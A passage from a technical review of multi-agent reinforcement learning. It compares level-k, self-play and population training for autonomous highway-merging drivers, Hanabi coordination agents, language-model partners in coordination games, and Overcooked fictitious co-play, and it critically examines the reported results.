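The test traffic was also closely related to the training traffic. All the learned drivers had the same network design, the same six actions, nearly the same reward and the same automatic braking, and all descended from one level-0 driver. In level-5 traffic, the level-3 driver met three levels it hadn't trained with (3, 4 and 5) and three it had (0, 1 and 2). The level-5 driver had trained with every level there except its own, but it hardly did better than level 3. Either level 3 coped well with unfamiliar drivers, or levels 3 and 4 drove very much like levels 1 and 2.

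Here, "model discrepancies" refers only to differences in how other drivers behave. Bouton and colleagues limited how fast and how far the cars could steer because their physics model was crude, but they did not test a driver in a car that handled differently from the one it had trained in. Their results support only the claim that, after this training, merging drivers did somewhat better among drivers much like those they had trained with.

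### Staged self-play at a zipper merge

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2019) offers better evidence on whether practice or opponents made the difference. The learner drives through a zipper merge, a short stretch of road where some cars in the left lane have to move right while most of those in the right lane have to move left. It controls steering, acceleration and turn signals, and shares the road with up to ten other cars.

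Training had three stages, and the learner kept its weights from one to the next. In stage 1, all the other cars were rule-based. In stage 2, 30% were rule-based, 30% used the finished stage-1 policy, and 40% used the learner's own current policy (self-play). In stage 3, 10% were rule-based, 20% used the stage-1 policy, 30% used the stage-2 policy, and 40% were self-play. The table gives success rates over 250 trials, with collision rates in brackets.

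| Driver | All other cars rule-based | Half rule-based, half stage-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8% (0.8%) | not tested |
| After stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) |
| After stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) |
| After stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) |

The stage-1 driver had learned to exploit the rule-based cars. When copies of itself replaced half of them, its success rate fell by almost 18 points and its collision rate tripled. Two more stages of training brought the success rate in this mixed traffic back to 94.8%, while the success rate among purely rule-based cars stayed about the same, with differences within the margin of error. If the extra training had made the driver better in general, both rates should have improved, so the gain in mixed traffic seems to have come from training against the new opponents, at least in this simulation.

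Tang's headline improvement, from 63% to 98%, compares different drivers in different traffic. The 63% is the success rate of a rule-based car among other rule-based cars, and the 98% is that of the final driver in the stage-3 mixture, which it had just trained on. In the same mixed traffic, the improvement was from 77.2% to 94.8%, and by then the learner had trained with both kinds of car in the mixture. Tang tested only the stage-1 driver with an unfamiliar kind of opponent, and it did badly. The study shows that a driver can overfit to its first opponents and that training with the next ones corrects this, but it doesn't show how the final driver would do with cars developed by someone else.

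### When each level trains only against the one below

In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) tested strict level-k drivers, each trained only against the level directly below. Their simulated road copies an entrance to the I-80 motorway in California, where recorded cars averaged 9.8 metres per second. The other cars were either all one level or a random mixture of levels 0 to 3. The table gives the percentage of 1,050 simulations that ended in a collision.

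| Traffic | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Driver that chooses a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | – |
| Same kind as the driver | 20.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Each fixed-level driver was safest in the traffic it had trained in. The level-1 driver crashed about 14 times as often among other level-1 drivers as among level-0 drivers, and it crashed in more than a third of its drives through mixed traffic. The level-3 driver crashed more often in mixed traffic than the level-2 driver, so a higher level was not reliably safer.

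These results are much worse than those of Bouton and colleagues, whose level-1 driver succeeded more than 90% of the time in all traffic. The traffic in *Act to Reason* was faster, but automatic braking is probably also part of the reason. The drivers in *Act to Reason* had to learn to brake for themselves, and about 90% of the level-1 crashes in the mixture were collisions with the car in front, which the car-following formula is designed to prevent. Much of the robustness of Bouton and colleagues' level-1 driver may therefore come from this built-in rule rather than from training against other drivers.

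The last column shows Köprülü and Yıldız's remedy, a driver that picks one of the three trained policies every half second and lets it choose the next move. It picks based on what it can see at that moment, with no memory of how the other cars have behaved. Its 1.5% collision rate in the mixture is far below that of any fixed-level driver. But it had trained in random mixtures of levels 0 to 3, so this test repeated its training conditions, while the fixed-level drivers had not trained in mixtures. A driver that chose its moves directly and trained in the same traffic might have done as well, but the study didn't include one.

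### Comparing level-k drivers with recorded traffic

Training against several levels would be more useful if the levels resembled the drivers a car will meet. Bouton and colleagues appeal to the behavioural research described earlier, in which assuming two or three steps of reasoning predicts people's play better than assuming equilibrium. That research used simple games with written rules, and it doesn't show that a neural network trained at level 2 drives like a person who reasons at level 2.

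Albaba and Yildiz (2020) made the comparison directly in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*. They trained strict level-k drivers up to level 3 on a simulated five-lane motorway. Their level-0 driver reacts only to the car ahead, for example by braking hard if that car is close and getting closer. The learned drivers can keep their speed, accelerate or brake (gently or hard), or change lanes in either direction. Each level took about 20 hours to train.

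Albaba and Yildiz then turned to recordings of 2,168 drivers on the US-101 motorway and 1,835 on the I-80. For each driver and each situation, they counted how often the driver took each action. They compared these counts with the model's probabilities using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |S_n(x) - H(x)|$$

$S_n$ is the driver's observed distribution over $n$ visits to the situation, and $H$ is the model's. The test rejects the model if a gap this large between the two would arise less than 5% of the time under a correct model. Albaba and Yildiz counted a situation as a success if the test did not reject the model there. As a baseline, they ran the same test on a model that picks every action with equal probability.

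The table shows the average percentage of situations in which the test did not reject each model. One version of the level-k model received exact distances and speeds, and the other received only coarse categories such as "close" and "far".

| Recording and minimum number of visits | Level-k, exact distances | Level-k, coarse categories | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-101, 3 visits | 76.7 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
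| US-101, 5 visits | 72.7 | 34.8 | 20.5 |
| I-80, 3 visits | 71.5 | 46.4 | 14.9 |
| I-80, 5 visits | 64.5 | 41.9 | 6.3 |

The version with exact distances fits human drivers much better than random choice does, including on the I-80, whose data Albaba and Yildiz had not used to design the model. (They had used the US-101 data, for example, to set how hard "hard braking" is.) The gap in fit between the two versions is as large as many of the gaps between the coarse version and random choice. So what a simulated driver can see strongly affects how human its driving looks, whatever its level.

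The 77% figure still doesn't mean that the model reproduces 77% of human driving, because a test with three observations can reject only a very poor fit. Suppose a driver brakes on all three visits to a situation and the model gives braking a probability of 0.4. The model would produce that result $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time, which is enough to avoid rejection, although the driver always brakes and the model usually doesn't. Random choice avoided rejection in a third of the US-101 situations. A perfect model would avoid rejection in about 95% of situations regardless of the number of visits, but the level-k model's rate falls when the minimum number of visits rises from three to five.

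The averages also don't separate the levels, so they cannot show whether people drive more like level 1 or level 3. The test looks at one decision at a time, so it doesn't show whether a stream of these simulated drivers would behave like real traffic. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız argue that adaptable drivers are more realistic, but they used the I-80 recordings only to set up the road, speeds and distances, and did not compare their simulated drivers' decisions with those of the people in the recordings.

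### Self-play with randomised drivers

Another way to vary the opponents is to randomise each driver's objectives. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation and learns from all their experiences at once. This is plain self-play, with no levels or stored policies, but the traffic still becomes more competent as the network improves.

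The variety comes from settings that the simulator draws separately for each road user, including size, how strongly it responds to throttle and steering (between 0.8 and 1.25 times normal), and the weights in its reward. A driver with a low penalty for crossing a stop line at red will run red lights, and a few drivers are willing to go against the traffic. Each driver knows only its own settings, so it has to be ready for both cautious and reckless drivers beside it. The simulator also causes up to 5% of drivers to occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% to brake sharply at random moments.

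The training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took just under ten days on eight graphics processors. One diagnostic scene resembles the task that Bouton and colleagues set, in which an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After $10^8$ steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After $5 \times 10^9$ steps they could merge, but those in the lane furthest from the opening usually failed, and at $10^{10}$ steps those cars succeeded only some of the time. By $10^{11}$ steps, or about 90 million kilometres, every car got through reliably. All the cars in this scene used the same policy, so it measures how well the policy merges among copies of itself and does not test robustness to unfamiliar drivers.

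The better evidence on how a policy handles drivers it didn't train with comes from three public benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran a single policy on all three without further training and compared it with systems built for each benchmark. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Other cars | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | rule-based, with scripted hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
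| nuPlan | rule-based, starting from recorded positions | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | rule-based, following recorded drivers' paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

Other teams wrote the rules for these cars, and none of the cars had appeared in training. This is a much harder test of robustness than one with descendants of the same level-0 driver. The roads were also new in nuPlan and Waymax, since Gigaflow trains on altered versions of eight artificial maps. In Waymax the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. (They also devised the combined Waymax score in the table, because that benchmark has no overall score of its own.)

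The paper misleadingly describes some of these tests as driving among recorded human drivers. In nuPlan and Waymax, recordings of people determine where the other cars start and, in Waymax, the paths they follow, but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model control how they accelerate and brake. The figure of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents measures only how well the policy drives among copies of itself, with every car set to drive safely.

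Later work has questioned how complete and repeatable Gigaflow's approach is. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps and gave all road users the same kind of dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with open software, as a step towards using such a driver in the Estonian city of Tartu. The models were competent but did not match Gigaflow's performance.

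### Self-play without the randomised drivers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a self-play driver trained with a fixed reward. They placed it in several kinds of traffic on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads. A drive scores zero if the driver causes a crash, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The table compares the self-play driver with PDM, a rule-based planner that has not trained against any traffic.

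| Other cars | Self-play driver | PDM |
|---|---|---|
| The same self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.1 |
| An imitation of human drivers | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed recordings of human drivers | 38.8 | 20.6 |

The self-play driver's score fell by about a third when replayed human drivers replaced its own copies. PDM's score fell by 29% with the same change, so most of the loss probably reflects harder traffic rather than overfitting. The self-play driver remained well ahead of PDM in every row.

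The collision rates are clearer evidence. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the self-play driver at intervals over $10^{11}$ steps of training. It caused almost no crashes among copies of itself at any point. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with more training. The gap was even larger for a second driver trained with a more detailed reward. Evidently, more self-play alone doesn't prepare a driver for other kinds of traffic.

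That makes it plausible that Gigaflow's randomised drivers account for much of its success on the benchmarks, as Distelzweig and colleagues claim. A direct comparison is harder to interpret. On nuPlan, the fixed-reward driver scored 67.2 against Gigaflow's 93.8, but it avoided collisions in 91.5% of scenes and did worst on comfort, which its reward ignored. Gigaflow also trained for about ten times as many steps. A cleaner test would be to train two drivers for the same length of time with the same average reward, and randomise the reward weights for only one of them.

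### Human conventions

Driving depends on conventions, and agents that train only with one another may become very skilful yet settle on conventions that nobody else uses, as with the levers in the first section. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads.

Distelzweig and colleagues measured this divergence with Waymo's realism score, which rates how closely simulated traffic matches recordings. Real recordings score 0.80 and random driving scores 0.41. An imitation model reached 0.74. The self-play driver scored 0.64, making it about as realistic as the Intelligent Driver Model, a one-line formula for following the car ahead, which scored 0.67. Three self-play versions with different driving styles, trained with randomised rewards, scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62 on an earlier edition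 of the same challenge, ahead of several models that had learned from human data.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried adding a small amount of human driving. They first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate people, then froze it and used it to restrain a self-play driver $\pi$. The driver minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

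where the first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second is a penalty that grows as the driver's action probabilities depart from the imitator's in the situations $o$ that the driver gets into, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The reward is only +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested these drivers in 10,000 new scenes where all other road users replayed recorded human movements. The imitation model in the last row had no self-play training.

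| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Drives off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, although the self-play driver already had the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated experience. The driver trained without human data tended to thread through narrow gaps, while the one trained with it waited for others to pass. However, the driver trained with human data left the road more often, and the share of drives that reached the goal without any collision or road departure was almost identical, at 96.7% without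 human data and 96.8% with it.

These numbers also matter for level-based curricula, because training on a hierarchy built from a hand-written level-0 driver exposes agents to human conventions no more than self-play does. Adding levels can make the traffic more skilful or varied without making it behave more like human traffic.

Replayed traffic is still only a partial substitute for human drivers, because the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the tested driver does. They may hit the tested car from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. Replay can test whether a driver can merge around recorded human driving, but not whether people would make room for it.

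## Hanabi: training all levels at once

While a merging driver mostly has to predict where other cars will go, a player of the card game Hanabi also has to work out what a partner meant by a move. Partners from different training runs often mean different things by the same move. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchies and populations of agents, but none gave high cross-play scores. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results from level-k reasoning by training all the levels at the same time.

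### Hints and private conventions

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. The team builds a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point per card. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of a chosen colour or number in the partner's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or plays a 5. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero if it loses all three.

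Hints are scarce, so teams benefit from giving them extra meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* gives the example of a team that names a card's colour only when the card is playable, so that "green" also means "play this card". Another team could use colour hints only for cards the partner should keep. As in the lever game, the convention a self-play team learns depends on chance during training.

The random relabelling of colours in other-play, described earlier, blocks some of these conventions. If $J$ is a team's average score and $\phi$ a relabelling of one player's colours, the agent maximises

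$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big]$$

Numbers can't be relabelled in this way, since a 1 has to come before a 2. Other-play agents therefore tend to settle on number-based conventions, which work badly with partners who signal by colour. In *Off-Belief Learning*, other-play agents averaged 22.81 points with each other and 4.05 with a bot that hints by colour. Other-play also requires the designer to know in advance which features of a game are interchangeable.

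### Why the first partner plays at random

Level-k training doesn't need that knowledge. Its level-0 policy picks uniformly among the legal moves, which affects how the next level learns to read hints. By Bayes' rule, a player who receives a hint should believe

$$P(\text{hand} \mid \text{hint}) \propto P(\text{hand})\, P(\text{hint} \mid \text{hand})$$

A partner with a convention gives a certain hint far more often with some hands than with others, so the last factor carries information. With a random partner, it is nearly the same for every hand that fits the hint. Level 1 therefore learns that "green" means only that these cards are green and the others are not. (It is not exactly the same, because a hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, simulated random hinters and found that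 plays failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted.)

Every training run starts from the same random policy. If each level were an exact and unique best response, separate runs would build identical hierarchies, and agents from different runs could interpret one another's moves.

The drawback is that level 1 also expects its partner to keep playing at random. A random partner soon wastes the team's lives, so telling it anything does little good. A small game in *Off-Belief Learning* shows the harm this can do. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess scores 0.5. Agents that train together agree on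 a code for the light and score 10. Agents paired from different runs score 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes match, so the sensible choice with a stranger is to remove the wall for a certain 5.

The cognitive-hierarchy agents in this experiment never found that solution. Level 1 ended the game for 1 point, and the higher levels learned arbitrary codes instead. This is a little surprising, because a level-1 Bob guesses correctly whenever he sees the animal, so a strict level-2 Alice should remove the wall. The opponent mixture may explain it. If half the Bobs that Alice trains with are still random, removing the wall loses 4.8 points on average with them and earns 5 with the rest. That averages 0.1 points, less than the 1 point she gets for ending the game.

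### Four training designs

Cui and colleagues used the same learning algorithm throughout, a deep Q-network with memory of the game so far. In the sequential design, each level trained for 24 hours against the already trained level below it, so five levels took five days.

In the synchronous design, all five levels started from random weights and trained simultaneously, also for 24 hours. Every 50 updates, each machine sent its newest weights to a central server and downloaded those of the level below. Level 3 thus began with a nearly random level 2 as its partner, and level 2 improved as they trained.

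The synchronous cognitive hierarchy drew partners from all the lower levels. Level 5 met levels 1 and 2 in about 37% of games each, level 3 in 20% and level 4 in 6%. (The Poisson parameter stated in the paper would give 33%, 33%, 22% and 11%, which is still mostly beginners.)

The last design added a sixth policy to the synchronous level-k hierarchy. It trained alongside the other five as a best response to a mixture of them, and played about 37% of its games with level 4, 37% with level 5, 18% with level 3, and the rest with lower levels. This mixture favours the strongest partners, whereas the merging study described earlier weighted every level equally.

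Cui and colleagues trained each design five times and tested the agents with three held-out bots. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that signals playable cards by number. Color Bot signals by colour because of an extra reward early in its training. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena. The percentages in brackets in the table show how often the team lost all its lives.

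| Agent | Level 4, same run | Level 4, other runs | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, level 5 | 22.77 (0.4%) | 17.04 (19.8%) | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Synchronous, level 5 | 23.47 (0.4%) | 23.16 (0.6%) | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 5 | – | – | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Co-trained best response | – | – | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |
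| Other-play | – | – | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | – | – | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |

(*Off-Belief Learning* reports the sequential agent's scores with Color Bot and Rank Bot the other way round, so one of the two papers has probably mislabelled them.)

### What the sequential levels learned

The sequential level 5 played well with the level 4 it had trained with and much worse with level 4 from other runs. If the only change had been that 19.8% of games scored zero, the average would have fallen from 22.77 to about 18.3, so lost lives account for roughly three quarters of the drop. The 19.8% figure is very uncertain (plus or minus 18 percentage points), so a few disastrous pairings may account for most of the zero scores.

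Cui and colleagues looked at the value estimates that led to these losses. In more than 90% of cases, the agent expected a positive return from playing the card that cost the last life and a negative return from hinting or discarding, either of which would have been safe. Estimates this wrong suggest that the agent had never learned about these situations.

The usual cross-play gap does not detect this problem. The sequential level 5 agent scored 16.97 with copies of itself and 17.17 with level 5 agents from other runs, so the gap shows no loss with unfamiliar partners. But the agent had trained with level 4, never with copies of itself. The fair comparison is between its score with the level 4 agent it trained with and its score with level 4 agents from other runs.

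Synchronous training almost eliminated the difference. Each level trained for 24 hours in both designs, so longer training can't explain the improvement, although it could in the merging study. The evidence for the co-trained best response is less clear. It beat the synchronous level 5 on every test in the table, but it also trained partly with level 5, which makes it something like a sixth level. Cross-play scores rose with every synchronous level (4.55, 15.67, 20.67, 21.05 and 22.14), so an ordinary level 6, which Cui and colleagues didn't report, might also have done better than level 5.

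Even the best response scored about six points lower with each of the three bots than in cross-play. Rank Bot and Color Bot rely on conventions it had no chance to learn, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it is still brittle with unseen partners. The cross-play partners differed only in their random seeds, which Wolski and colleagues found to be a fair substitute for independent code only for other-play.

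### Why a changing partner might help

Cui and colleagues think that randomness makes the difference. A new network's value estimates are all small and similar, so its choices are close to random. They become more definite as training continues. A synchronous learner meets its partner at every stage of this process, and a series of policies is, taken together, more random than its members are on average. In terms of entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable a choice is,

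$$H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi^t\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi^t)$$

Suppose a partner always hints the colour of a playable card in the first half of training and always hints its number in the second. The partner is predictable at any moment, but a learner that has to do well throughout can't rely on either habit.

This should help in two ways. The learner sees a wider range of situations, so it is less likely to encounter unfamiliar ones with a new partner. It also can't infer as much from a partner's choices, so it relies more on the literal content of the hints.

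To test the second effect, Cui and colleagues trained one model to guess hidden cards from the play of the final level 1, and another from the play of level 1 at several points during training. The first had a cross entropy of 1.58 and the second 1.70, where a higher number means worse guesses. Assuming natural logarithms, the second model typically gave the true cards about 11% less probability. So a changing partner's play reveals less about the hidden cards, at least at level 1. The test doesn't show that this is why the higher levels coordinated better. A direct test would repeat sequential training with frozen partners that occasionally make random moves.

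Later work without a hierarchy supports the idea that randomness matters. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary self-play with a bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out. After training, the agents always chose their most probable action. Raising the bonus weight from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed two-player agents' scores with their training partners (24.51 to 24.48), but it raised their cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

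In an idealised setting with a separate set of adjustable numbers for every possible history, Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus makes training reach the same policy from every starting point, but that policy can be a bad one. In the game Yokai, agents did as well with strangers as with their training partners only when the bonus was so large that they learned almost nothing. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing Bob the animal loses 8 points, a large bonus made Alice give up, because she couldn't count on Bob to guess correctly. A random partner discourages arbitrary codes, but it can also discourage clear communication when communicating loses points.

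### Too many beginners

The same problem may have lowered the cognitive hierarchy's scores. Its level 5 scored 21.42 in cross-play and 14.59 with Clone Bot, compared with 22.14 and 15.86 for the synchronous level 5. About three quarters of its partners came from levels 1 and 2, and level 1 plays very poorly, scoring about 4 with copies of itself. A learner that trains mostly with weak partners gets little practice in the skilled play that requires a good partner.

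Cui and colleagues add that hints from a mixture of levels are less reliable, because the same hint may come from partners with different habits. The learner also has less reason to give hints if most of its partners can't use them well. The harm more likely comes from the weight on weak partners than from mixing levels, since the co-trained best response also played with every level and did better. Equal weights may have done less harm in traffic because a merging driver can respond to what other cars are doing without a shared code.

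### Separating the past from the future

*Off-Belief Learning* keeps the useful part of a random partner without the damaging part. The agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them, but plans on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. If $h$ is what the agent has seen so far, it values an action $a$ as

$$Q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\text{return from } a \text{ in state } s, \text{ then following } \pi_1\big]$$

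where $B_{\pi_0}$ is the agent's belief about the hidden cards if $\pi_0$ had made all the past moves. When $\pi_0$ is random, the agent takes hints literally but still expects its partner to use them sensibly. In the cat-and-dog game, it removes the wall at level 1. In Hanabi, level 1 averages 20.85 in cross-play, compared with 4.55 for the synchronous level 1 of Cui and colleagues, so literal hints alone are enough for a fairly good score.

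Each later level uses the level below as its new $\pi_0$, which reintroduces conventions one step at a time. For a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing actions, the method has only one solution, so separate training runs should find nearly the same policy. By level 4, the cross-play score is 23.76.

The drawback is that training needs a simulator that can be set to any hypothetical state, whereas the level-k hierarchy needs only ordinary games. At each step, a second network predicts what cards the player might hold, and the simulator plays the next few moves from there.

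Which method is more robust depends on the measure. Off-belief learning has the higher average over the three bots because it scores so well with Color Bot, but the co-trained best response has the higher minimum score, 16.59 against 14.46. Cui and colleagues present their own method's 16.59 with Clone Bot as the best result and give off-belief learning 16.00, but *Off-Belief Learning* itself reports 16.76, so the two are about equal with that bot.

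Higher levels of off-belief learning didn't help with every partner either. From level 2 to level 4, the score with Color Bot rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. As in the guessing game, another level of reasoning helps only if the partner reasons in a compatible way.

### Levels inside a single update

Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use levels for a different purpose. When teammates learn together, each one normally adjusts to what the others were doing before the update, although they are all changing simultaneously. The new method works out everyone's update, then starts again from the old parameters and works out a better update in response. With $\theta_i$ for agent $i$'s current parameters, $\eta_i$ for its learning rate and $J_i$ for its expected return,

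$$\theta_i^{(k)} = \theta_i + \eta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i\big(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

where $\theta_{-i}^{(k-1)}$ stands for the other agents' parameters at the previous level, and level 0 is the current policies. After $K$ rounds, each agent makes the last update and training continues. Two rounds gave most of the benefit, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to $K$.

With two rounds, the method matched or beat the other algorithms on 9 of 11 maps in a fast simulation of StarCraft battles. It also did well at controlling simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. In both cases, agents played with the teammates they had trained with, so the results don't show whether the method helps with unfamiliar partners. The method might even help a team settle on a private convention sooner.

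### Human-like partners

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built a harder test with better stand-ins for people. They trained networks to imitate human play in more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the human style. The reinforcement learning matters because pure imitation is fragile. Before it, the two bots for two-player games scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and afterwards in at most 0.1%. Clone Bot learned only by imitation, so low scores with it may partly reflect its own fragility.

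The improved bots average 22.76 when they play with copies of themselves. Playing with these bots, off-belief learning averaged 21.04, an agent trained with a population of past checkpoints 14.01, other-play 13.91 and self-play 10.16. The initial comparison didn't include the synchronous hierarchy or its best response. Training against an imitation bot built from all the human games gave 22.59, but the same approach gave only 19.41 when limited to the 1,858 two-player games the team released publicly. Off-belief learning did better than that without any human data. The bots only simulate human players, and Dizdarević and colleagues list games with real people as future work.

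Fukushima and colleagues offer a possible reason why off-belief learning does well. For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards, then compared this with how often such plays failed. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, so their hints must have carried extra meaning. For off-belief agents, the difference rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Level-5 agents played cards that looked riskier (a predicted failure rate of 24.1%, compared with 7.8% at level 1) but failed less often (about 2.4% of the time, compared with 6.2%). By this measure, higher-level agents rely on implied meaning almost as much as people do, though not necessarily on the same conventions.

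People also seem to look for implied meaning when there is none. In older recorded games with three rule-based programs, people played cards with a predicted failure rate of about 40% whichever program they played with. Those plays failed 14.4% of the time with the better of the two programs that chose hints to convey an intention, and 34.4% of the time with the third, which didn't. An agent that gives only literal hints may therefore mislead a human partner.

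### Language models as partners

Large language models can play these games from a written description, without practising them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps them coordinate with strangers. In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each had reasoned that its reading was the usual or natural one.

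More capable models weren't reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures again came from assuming a convention that the partner didn't share. For example, the player receiving a hint might assume it should play all the hinted cards when the partner hadn't meant that.

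Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short set of written principles, including a warning against arbitrary conventions. With these, the models consistently removed the wall, and GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of nine games. But the same principles made the models too cautious in games where partners could have built up a convention as they played, and the models kept choosing the safe option.

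## Shared kitchens: past checkpoints as partners of graded skill

Practice with near-random partners held back some of the Hanabi agents, but in a simpler cooperative cooking game, practice with untrained and half-trained partners made agents much better at working with unfamiliar partners, including people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed this with fictitious co-play, which takes its training partners from the start, middle and end of earlier training runs.

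### The cooking game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted the video game Overcooked to test how well agents cooperate with people. Two chefs share a small kitchen on a grid. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions (or tomatoes, in some versions) in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to a serving counter. Both chefs earn the same reward for each delivery. At each step a chef can stand still, move in one of four directions, or use whatever is in front of it.

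The five standard kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the chefs easily block each other. Another is a ring, where both chefs have to walk in the same direction. In the "forced coordination" kitchen, one chef can only pass ingredients and dishes over a counter, and the other can only cook and serve. In the remaining two, the chefs do best by dividing the work.

Here too, agents that train together develop their own habits, such as always walking clockwise. Carroll and colleagues warned that such an agent may fail badly with a human partner who doesn't follow those habits. They recommended training with a model of human behaviour, which requires recordings of people playing. Strouse and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need these recordings.

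### Partners at three levels of skill

Fictitious co-play has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play for a billion steps each, with a different random seed for each agent.
2. Keep three checkpoints (saved copies) of each agent: the untrained network, the copy that scores closest to half of the agent's final score, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with all of them, drawing one at random for each episode.

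If $\pi_{i,c}$ is checkpoint $c$ of agent $i$ and $J$ is the team's average score, the new agent maximises

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{c=1}^{3} J(\pi, \pi_{i,c})$$

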